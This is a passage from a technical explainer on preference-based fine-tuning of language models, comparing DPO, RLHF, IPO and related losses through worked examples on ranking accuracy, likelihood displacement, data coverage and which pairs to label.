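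p − (1 − p)/R_θ,

which is zero when R_θ = (1 − p)/p. For a response that wins 80% of the time, that is 1/4, whatever h is. The choice of h affects only the positive factor, and so how strongly each pair pulls on the policy during training. We can compare DPO with h(R) = R²/2, setting the pull on an undecided pair to 1 in each case:

| Policy's predicted chance that the recorded winner wins | Pull under DPO | Pull under h(R) = R²/2 |
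|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 8.1 |

DPO's updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly. With the squared function, training keeps widening the gap between the two responses, and only reversed pairs in the data counteract this. A dataset that contains each pair only once has no reversed pairs, so two losses with the same theoretical optimum can produce very different models.

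Kim and colleagues also propose a way to rescale these gradients, called scaled Basu's power divergence. In their experiments, versions of BPO improved on DPO in both win rate and entropy, whereas two earlier generalisations, f-DPO and f-PO, improved one but worsened the other. A Llama 3 8B Instruct model trained with BPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which they report as the best result for a model built on Llama 3 8B.

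Since DPO and the other losses in the family have the same optimum, these gains must come from how training proceeds with limited data and an imperfect network, so they are not evidence that the preferences encode a change from the reference. Kim and colleagues note that BPO also works with the targets that other DPO variants define, so a trainer who interprets the preferences differently could change the target and keep the loss.

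## Can a policy learn the right change and still favour the worse response?

A policy can learn exactly the right change from the preference data and still give the worse response more probability. Under the difference reading, the labels indicate how far the policy should move from the reference. If the reference favours the worse response strongly enough, the policy will still favour it after that move.

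Let y be the better response in a pair and y′ the worse one, and write δ(π) for a policy's log-margin, log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x). Taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum gives

δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β.

The target favours the better response only if this sum is positive, which requires

δ(π_ref) > −(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β.

In the earlier example, A beats C 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. But the reference makes C six times as likely as A, a log-margin of −1.79. At β = 1, the target's log-margin is the sum of these, −0.41, so the target still makes C 1.5 times as likely as A. Any β below 0.77 would make A more likely than C.

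### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only when the order is right?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They define an *undesirable solution space* of policies for which δ(π_ref) < δ(π) < 0, meaning that they have improved on the reference but still favour the worse response. As their main theorem, they claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference meets the condition on every pair in the data. They say that where it fails, DPO optimises only for an advantage relative to the reference.

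But the RLHF optimum can also lie in the undesirable space. In the example, its log-margin is −0.41, between −1.79 and 0. According to an appendix to the paper, RLHF also favours the worse response in such cases, and this is the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. For the theorem to hold, DPO would have to reach a different policy from the RLHF optimum.

When labels are drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum minimises the expected DPO loss on every pair at once, even when δ(π*) is negative. This is because, for any reference and β, the optimum's log-ratio rewards give the true probability of winning for every pair, and the expected DPO loss is lowest at exactly those probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had already derived this shared optimum with no such condition on the reference.

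The proof that the condition is necessary goes wrong in its treatment of the labels. It starts from the RLHF optimum, makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and concludes that the DPO loss has fallen. This counts only the comparisons that the better response wins. Suppose we move probability from C to A until the two are equal:

| Loss on the pair A and C | RLHF optimum | A and C made equal |
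|---|---|---|
| When A wins (80%) | 0.223 | 0.154 |
| When C wins (20%) | 1.609 | 1.946 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.513 |

The change lowers the loss only if we leave out C's wins. If A won every time, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and DPO would have no finite optimum. The appendix does place DPO's optimum at an infinite margin. Yang and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the worse response sometimes wins, but they also take every recorded winner to have the higher score.

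This step of the proof also doesn't use the failed condition. The same change to the policy would lower the one-sided loss when the reference already favours the better response, although the other half of the theorem says that the RLHF policy is optimal in that case. For every reference, the DPO and RLHF optima agree with Bradley-Terry labels and disagree with one-sided labels and finite scores. The paper's condition for the correct order is still right, as is its warning that a falling DPO loss doesn't show which response the policy favours.

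The equivalence holds only if the policy class contains the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. The reference policy gives all three equal probability, so an unrestricted optimum would rank them correctly. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each other pair, DPO produced probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which puts the best response last. With ten comparisons for each pair, it produced 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31. So when the policy class is restricted, the order can depend on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected. A language model is far more flexible, but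 its responses also share parameters.

### Adding a demand for the right order

Yang and colleagues propose a method called Constrained Preference Optimization. (Its abbreviation, CPO, also stands for contrastive preference optimisation, an older and unrelated method.) It adds a reward for large log-margins to the RLHF objective:

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E_D[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)].

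The last average runs over the recorded pairs, and γ is the weight that the trainer gives it. From this objective they derive a DPO-style loss that subtracts a margin from the difference in log-ratio rewards:

γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

In the exact derivation, this expression contains the optimal policy's probabilities. Those are unknown, so Yang and colleagues substitute the reference policy's, which also keeps the margin fixed during training. They prove that a large enough γ puts every pair in the right order.

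For A and C at β = 1, their formula gives a γ threshold of about 0.035. This guarantee also leaves out the comparisons that C wins, which have the same margin in the opposite direction. If we include them and consider only this pair, A is still slightly less likely than C at the optimum for γ = 0.035, and γ has to reach about 0.05 to correct the order.

The margin is also hard to take literally for real text. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, 1/π_ref is about 10^30. At γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the margin would be far larger than any log-ratio reward, and every pair would keep its full weight in the gradient throughout training. The experiments either used a rescaled margin or tested something close to a loss that widens every log-margin without limit.

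In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with response pairs labelled by a reward model. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
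| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 26.6% | 32.6% |

The 90% interval for the new method on Arena-Hard runs from 30.7% to 35.0%. It overlaps with SimPO's and lies just above DPO's. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are small.

A second experiment deliberately made the reference worse. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest, starting from the damaged model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and the constrained method's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. These results are better evidence for the constrained method than the main results are. They suggest that someone training from a poor reference should aim for a larger change than DPO does. But the experiment did not include an RLHF model trained from the damaged references, so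 it did not test whether RLHF would have done better than DPO, as we would expect from their theorem.

### How often trained models have the order right

Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues measured the *ranking accuracy* of existing models, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of the log-ratio reward instead compares how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference. They point out that we sample from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference.

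They also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would reach. If a proportion α of raters preferred y_w, the score difference is log(α/(1 − α)), and the formula above gives δ(π*). The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which δ(π*) is positive. It depends on β, so they calculated it for a range of β values. The table compares it with the accuracy they measured on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how several raters voted.

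| Model | Measured | Idealised, median | Idealised, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 90–100% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 91–100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 67–100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 91–100% |

The measured figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. With average log-probabilities per token, the four models scored 53% or 54%, and the idealised medians were 73% to 98%. Across both ways of scoring, the measured figures were 19 to 59 percentage points below the idealised medians.

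Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and followed 1,000 training pairs to see how the gap arises. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

They prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on it is at most −log σ(−βδ(π_ref)), where δ(π_ref) is the reference's log-margin on the pair. For a win by A over C at β = 1, this threshold is 0.154. The loss starts at 0.693 and falls only to 0.223 at the optimum, so even a perfectly trained policy still favours C. When the reference's log-margin is −47 and β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.009.

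A log-margin of that size is ordinary. Yang and colleagues found that the log-margins of Llama 3 8B Instruct on their training pairs had a standard deviation of 46.7. They report that 45.5% of these pairs failed their condition at β = 0.1, so the idealised ranking accuracy was 54.5%. Chen and colleagues' median accuracies on the same measure are all above 90%.

The models and data differ, and so do the estimates of how strongly judges prefer the better response. Chen and colleagues used the raters' votes and set α just below 1 where the raters were unanimous, which implies odds large enough to overturn almost any reference. Yang and colleagues' score differences averaged 0.02, which would mean that the better response wins only about 50.5% of comparisons. If those scores came straight from the reward model that labelled the pairs, they may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale. How much of the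 measured gap is a failure of training therefore depends on preference strengths that neither dataset measures well.

### Attempts to correct the order

Later researchers disagreed about whether training should focus on wrongly ranked pairs. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a factor that depends on how well the log-ratio rewards rank it. Giving wrongly ranked pairs more weight produced a worse model than DPO, and giving them less weight produced a better one. With less weight on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 48.2% with DPO. These results are only indirect evidence about pairs that the policy's own probabilities rank wrongly, because *FocalPO* uses the ranking given by the log-ratio rewards.

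Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO reduces the weight on a pair too early when the reference favours the rejected response. They call this *premature satisfaction*. Suppose the reference's log-margin is −3, the policy has reached −1, and β is 1. The weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected response. A loss with no reference would give it a weight of 0.73. Whether the reduction is too early depends on the target, however. If the chosen response wins 88% of comparisons, a log-margin of −1 is the target under the difference reading.

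The HyPO method replaces the reference's log-margin with zero whenever it is negative. For A and C alone, its optimum would make A 3.2 times as likely as C. That falls between the direct reading's target, which makes A four times as likely as C, and the difference reading's target, which makes it two-thirds as likely.

In a matched comparison on UltraFeedback, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. A better reference would still have misranked many pairs, since even a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO had about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify errors where the reference is right and the label is wrong.

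*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss only when the policy gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. The penalty applies to the response that the reference model would produce by greedy decoding.

### Does the order matter if we sample from the policy?

A policy samples from all possible responses, not just the two in a recorded pair, so how often it responds well depends on the total probability of the good responses. Ranking accuracy may not reflect that total at all. The earlier example policy explains its answer 90% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and gives a stock reply the other 10%. If judges prefer every explanation to the stock reply, its ranking accuracy on those pairs is zero, because each wording has a probability of only 0.09%. It still does what the judges prefer 90% of the time. A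 policy can also rank a pair correctly and be useless, for example if it gives the good response 2% probability, the bad one 1% and gibberish the remaining 97%.

Length and wording also affect probabilities far more than preferences do. A log-margin of 46.7, one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, means that one response is about 10^20 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, an 80% preference changes that ratio by a factor of only about a million. Many of the pairs still ranked wrongly after training probably differ in length and phrasing in ways that nobody would want training to reverse.

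Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They used GPT-4 to judge 500 responses and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They saw a similar pattern when they varied the strength of the reference term in the loss. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pre-training.

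Models that agree more with the labels may still be more capable. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) used average log-probability per token to measure how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with the labelled pairs in RewardBench. Agreement rose with model size and with instruction tuning. Agreement could therefore serve as a measurement of a model, but this doesn't show that training a model to agree more would make it better.

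The order matters more when people use a model's probabilities to judge other responses, which Chen and colleagues warn about, or when each answer has only one wording. If A, B and C are the options in a multiple-choice question, the target at β = 1 answers C 37.5% of the time and A 25%. The reference answers C 60% of the time and A 10%, so the target is an improvement, but a trainer might reasonably find it unacceptable.

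## What stays undetermined when comparisons are few?

The uniqueness results so far assume that the data eventually include every pair of responses, with enough labels to show how often each response wins. A real dataset usually has only a few pairs per prompt, often just one, and a single label for each pair. Even when the reference policy and β are fixed, such data leave two things undetermined: how much total probability the uncompared responses should have, and how large the gap between the compared ones should be.

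### Probability outside the recorded pairs

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between the log-ratio rewards of the two responses being compared. Suppose the data for a prompt compare only A and B, and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.2 each and all other responses 0.6 in total. A policy that changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 has the same loss at any β as one that changes them to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because both make A twice as likely as B. If A wins two-thirds of the time and β is 1, both policies match that win rate exactly.

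The two policies imply different results for comparisons that nobody made. If all the other responses have the same score, the first policy is the target when B would beat each of them 60% of the time, and the second is the target when each of them would beat A 94% of the time.

More generally, we can draw a graph that links any two responses the data compare. Gaps add up along the links, so the labels can determine every gap within a connected group. They don't determine the gap between two separate groups, and DPO can move probability from one group to another without changing the loss.

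Several papers had reported that DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They studied it in a very small experiment in which the model's response is a single token indicating whether it agrees with a statement. After training the model to imitate the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

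| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No; Yes, Yeah |

The first row is harmless, since the variants differ from the chosen token only in capitalisation or a leading space. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

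### Why the opposite answer can gain

A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each possible next token z by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector W_z. A training step on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The score of any other token z therefore changes in proportion to the inner product of W_z with W₊ − W₋.

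Imagine that the tokens lie on a single axis, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never, a more emphatic No, at −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden vector in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards Yes:

| Token | Before | After moving 1 unit | After moving 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.850 | 0.529 | 0.135 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Yes | 0.100 | 0.460 | 0.864 |

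No starts out 17 times as likely as Never and ends up 126 times as likely, so the loss falls throughout.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let S₊ and S₋ be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model computes while reading the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²,

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, which is a simplification. To check the prediction, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall.

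Displacement was most harmful in an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they were similar to each other, like No and Never. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT.

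A comparison between two refusals contains no information about whether to refuse, so that choice depended on the network's geometry instead of the labels. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusal rates and raised them more than adding an imitation term to the loss did.

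A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be correct. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data while raising that of a better response outside it. For example, suppose three responses have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data compare only the first two, but the model represents the score as a multiple of a feature with values 1, 2 and 3, so it can extrapolate to the third. At β = 0.5, the target policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59, so both compared responses should lose probability.

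The DPO loss can't distinguish this case from the one where Yes replaces No. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, since DPO improves many models. (Won and colleagues offer another explanation, based on entropy, which the section on real datasets discusses.)

### A pair with only one label

DPO has no finite optimum when one response wins every comparison, which is always the case for a pair with a single label. The loss on the pair is 0.693 at a score gap of 0, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If the better response wins 80% of the time, a single label pushes the gap towards plus infinity 80% of the time and towards minus infinity the other 20%.

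The log-ratio margin at the optimum is the score gap divided by β, so an infinite gap gives an infinite margin however large β is. The margin stays finite only because training ends and the other pairs share the network's parameters.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. If x is the log-ratio margin between the winner and the loser, the loss can be written as

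(βx − 1)².

A single label now has a finite best margin of 1/β, so a larger β does hold the policy closer to the reference. If a pair is labelled repeatedly and one response wins a fraction p of the labels, its best margin is (2p − 1)/β. When p is 80%, that is 0.6/β, compared with 1.39/β under DPO.

IPO's squared loss implies a less plausible model of preferences than Bradley-Terry. It matches a judge whose probability of preferring y to y′ is ½ plus half the difference in scores. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, each gap is 0.6 and the gap between A and C is 1.2, so A would have to win 110% of its comparisons with C. If A instead beats C 94% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, no set of scores minimises IPO's loss on all three pairs at once. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted policy is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears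 in the data.

In practice the finite margin may matter more than the mismatch. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts with each loss. According to a Gemini judge, the model trained with DPO's loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the one trained with the squared loss kept its gains. With the squared loss, using the reference policy gave slightly but consistently better results than leaving it out.

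They also measured the average margin at the end of training:

| Loss, with the reference policy | β | Average log-ratio margin | Curvature of the loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

DPO's margin corresponds to a score gap of 7.3, or a 99.9% chance that the recorded winner wins. The *curvature* measures how sharply the loss bends as the score gap changes. When it is close to zero, very different gaps have almost the same loss, so the data barely constrain the policy. The two methods used different values of β, each tuned for its own loss, so the difference between their margins can't be attributed to the loss functions alone.

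Fisch and colleagues (2024) proposed reward-model distillation instead, which fits a separate reward model and then trains the policy to match its score gaps rather than the recorded wins. If the reward model scores two responses 1.39 apart, training at β = 0.1 moves the policy's log-ratio margin towards 13.9 and no further. Yun and colleagues' preference distillation, described earlier, is similar but has a different target. However, the reward model usually learns from the same single labels with the same logistic loss, so its gaps are sensible only if it has generalised from similar pairs or its training stopped early enough. The main advantage of using a reward model is that it can also score responses that nobody compared, so the trainer can constrain their probabilities too.

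### How much of the response space the data must cover

Song and colleagues ask which responses the data must include for DPO or RLHF to guarantee a good policy. They assume the pairs come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* means no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is below some limit. They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF but that DPO needs global coverage.

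Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference never writes the third. Here is a version with numbers, at β = 1:

| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Target | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| A policy DPO might return | 0.603 | 0.302 | 0.095 |

The last policy has the correct gap between the first two responses, and its log-ratio rewards are only 0.1 below the true scores. But it gives 9.5% of its probability to a third response that has zero probability under the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. The real DPO loss constrains the policy even less. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the loss, so the third response could have a probability of 0.99.

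RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The RLHF optimum must score at least as high on the training objective as the reference, whose penalty is zero. The optimum's expected reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R′, so its divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. Coverage therefore matters only for policies within that distance. Without a bound on the scores, RLHF could fail in the same way. Song and colleagues defend the bound by noting that trainers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

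The guarantees are too weak to predict how a real model will perform. Global coverage holds for some finite C because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. But the bound on DPO's shortfall is proportional to C, and C is at least 1/π_ref for every response, which was about 10^30 in the earlier 100-token example. Local coverage can be poor as well. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20. A policy within that limit could give half its probability to a response that is about 10^17 times less likely under the reference.

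Agarwal and colleagues appear to contradict the need for global coverage. Their bound on the divergence from the target policy requires the data to cover only the responses that the target would write:

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)(Cε/c).

Here ε is how far the policy's loss exceeds the minimum, c is the curvature, and R bounds the log-ratio margins. C is the same kind of coverage coefficient as in Yun and colleagues' bound.

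Two differences reconcile the results. First, Agarwal and colleagues assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, which rules out a reference policy that gives the third response zero probability. Second, they average the divergence over the target policy's responses, and the target also gives the third response zero probability. In the table, KL(π* ‖ π) is only 0.1, although π produces the third response about 10% of the time.

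The bound also shows why large margins are dangerous. Even with the average margins from the summarisation experiment as R, e^R is about 100 for the squared loss and more than 10^31 for DPO's loss.

If stray probability is the problem, a trainer can penalise it directly. Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss but add a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. They call the method Hybrid Preference Optimization. (They also abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' HyPO.) For summarisation with Pythia models, GPT-4 judged the results:

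| Model | DPO win rate | Hybrid win rate | DPO divergence | Hybrid divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The hybrid method still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may generalise better, a possibility their coverage theory doesn't address.

### Margin and connectivity

A dataset can include every response and still be uninformative because of which responses it compares. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how well a fitted score ranks new pairs. The *margin* of a pair is the difference between the two true scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the fitted score ranks the pair correctly.

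*Connectivity* measures whether the comparisons would reveal a mistake. Take two candidate scores f and g from the set that the model can represent. Let Q be the distribution of responses on which we will test the score, and write Δf for the difference that f assigns to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

λ = (average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g under Q),

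where the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If λ is zero or close to it, two scores can agree on almost every recorded pair and disagree on the test pairs.

When a single prompt has m possible responses with a free score for each, and Q is uniform, λ has a simple form. We draw the graph of compared responses again and weight each link by the share of comparisons that it receives. The graph's *Laplacian* is a matrix L for which θᵀLθ equals the weighted sum of (θᵢ − θⱼ)² over the links. Connectivity is m times its second-smallest eigenvalue. With four responses and equally frequent comparisons, this gives:

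| Pairs compared | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2.67 |
| One response against each of the others | 1.33 |
| A chain: A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.78 |
| Two separate pairs: A–B, C–D | 0 |

If A is compared with B, B with C, and C with D, the estimated gap between A and D is the sum of three estimates, so their errors accumulate. If the only comparisons are A with B and C with D, more labels for those pairs can't determine how the first pair compares with the second.

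Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs that the fitted score puts in the right order. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it is at least

P(margin ≥ k) − D · Comp/(k²λ)

for every positive k. D is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the model class and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. The proof is short. A pair with a margin of at least k can be ranked wrongly only if the error in its gap is at least k, and the share of pairs with such errors is at most the average squared error divided by k². The average squared error is in turn at most a multiple of Comp/λ.

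Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the bound on the average squared error is 0.04. Then the guaranteed accuracy is 0.9 − 0.04/0.25, or 74%. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound on the error and reduces the guaranteed accuracy to 58%.

Large margins also make the size of a gap harder to estimate, because when one response nearly always wins, each label is predictable and conveys little about that size. The constants in the proof reflect this through the curvature of the logistic loss at the largest gap allowed. The curvature is 0.105 if scores lie between −1 and 1, and 0.00005 if they lie between −5 and 5. The theorem is also about ranking, whereas a policy depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

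Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 16 responses, where a small network generated the true scores and another network of the same design learned them. They varied one factor at a time:

- They replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. Accuracy improved, especially with few comparisons and on the pairs that had been closest.
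- They kept the scores and changed the source of the rejected responses. Sources that wrote almost only very bad or very good responses had low connectivity, and accuracy was poor. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.
- They chose the source of rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This helped when the true scores were far apart. When they were close together, the small margins limited accuracy and better connectivity made no difference.

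The second result is what one would expect from a worst-case measure. Low connectivity means that the data would miss some possible mistake, but the network may not make that particular mistake. Estimating connectivity also required an optimisation that was unstable when connectivity was low. With the easiest rejected responses, repeated estimates averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation nearly as large. (Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real datasets, which a later section covers.)

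### Which pairs to label

A developer who can't label every pair can choose which ones to label. Because generating responses is cheap compared with human labelling, Han and colleagues propose generating many responses per prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative comparisons. They measure success by the RLHF objective, J, rather than by ranking accuracy.

For each pair e, let g(e) be the gradient of its log-ratio reward gap with respect to the model's parameters. It shows how the gap would respond to a small change in each parameter. If a design D specifies how often to label each pair, its information matrix is the average of g(e)g(e)ᵀ:

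Σ_D = E_D[g(e) g(e)ᵀ].

The comparisons contain no information about a parameter direction v if moving along it leaves every labelled gap unchanged, so that g(e)ᵀv = 0 for every pair e in the design. Some of these directions are harmless because they add the same amount to every response's score. Others change the policy, such as the direction in the opening example that moves probability from A and B to everything else. If all the candidate responses are near-duplicates, more labels will never provide information about the directions that change the policy.

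Han and colleagues assume that the design covers every direction that matters, and they study those that it covers only weakly. They prove that DPO's shortfall after n comparisons is, with high probability and for large enough n, at most

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (constant/n) · tr(I Σ_D†).

I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the target policy responds to each parameter, and Σ_D† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_D. The trace is large when a parameter direction strongly affects the policy but has little effect on the labelled gaps. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any method of estimating the policy, so the trace is a sensible quantity to minimise.

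For a small example, suppose a prompt has four responses, the target is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 1. The trace is then:

| How the pairs are chosen | Trace |
|---|---|
| Drawing two responses in proportion to the target | 0.99 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.89 |
| The best design | 0.71 |

The first method uses 74% of its labels to compare the two common responses and gives little information about how the rare ones compare with them. It would need about 38% more labels than the best design to reach the same bound. The best design gives the common pair 44% of the labels, each of the four mixed pairs about 13% and the rare pair 6%.

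The best design depends on the target, which the trainer doesn't know yet, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy in its place. Their guarantee weakens as the target moves further from the reference. In simulations, the design based on the reference did almost as well as the one based on the true target, and choosing pairs by their probability under the reference did worst.

They also tested the method on real models. With 175 comparisons of film reviews, GPT-2 Large reached a better trade-off between reward and divergence. For Anthropic's dialogues, they selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 training pairs. Pythia 2.8B trained on these pairs won more often at all three sampling temperatures than when trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. This second test involved choosing among existing comparisons rather than creating better ones.

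### When the model class is restricted

Restricting the class of policies or rewards can supply information that the comparisons lack. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, comparing only the first two responses gives a connectivity of zero if each response has a free score. If the score must be a multiple of the feature, connectivity rises to 1.5, and the gap between the first two responses determines the third score. But this result comes from the assumption about the feature, so if the third response were actually the worst, the same labels would still raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.59. Geng and colleagues' model extrapolated in this way when it learned to write 81 headings from responses with two or three.

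When the class excludes the true optimum, DPO and RLHF no longer aim at the same policy. In the earlier example of a misspecified policy, a single parameter set all three probabilities and the true scores were 1, 2 and 0. We can calculate the RLHF objective for each result at β = 1:

| Policy | First | Second | Third | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
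| DPO, mostly comparing first and third | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Optimum without the restriction | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.31 |

DPO selects the policy whose log-ratio rewards best predict the labels, and with the uneven data that policy is worse than no training. Given the true scores and perfect optimisation, RLHF selects the policy in the class with the highest objective value.

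DPO has the advantage if the reward model is restricted instead. When the policy class contains the optimum but no reward model in its class can represent the true scores, DPO still reaches the optimum with enough comparisons of every pair, whereas RLHF optimises the wrong scores. If both classes are restricted, either method can perform better.

Early stopping can restrict the policy class, as the network's architecture can. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as such a restriction because a model trained for a limited number of small steps can't get far from where it started. Most DPO runs are stopped early, since the loss has no finite optimum when each comparison has only one label. The final policy therefore also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

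## What is recovered when no single score explains the comparisons?

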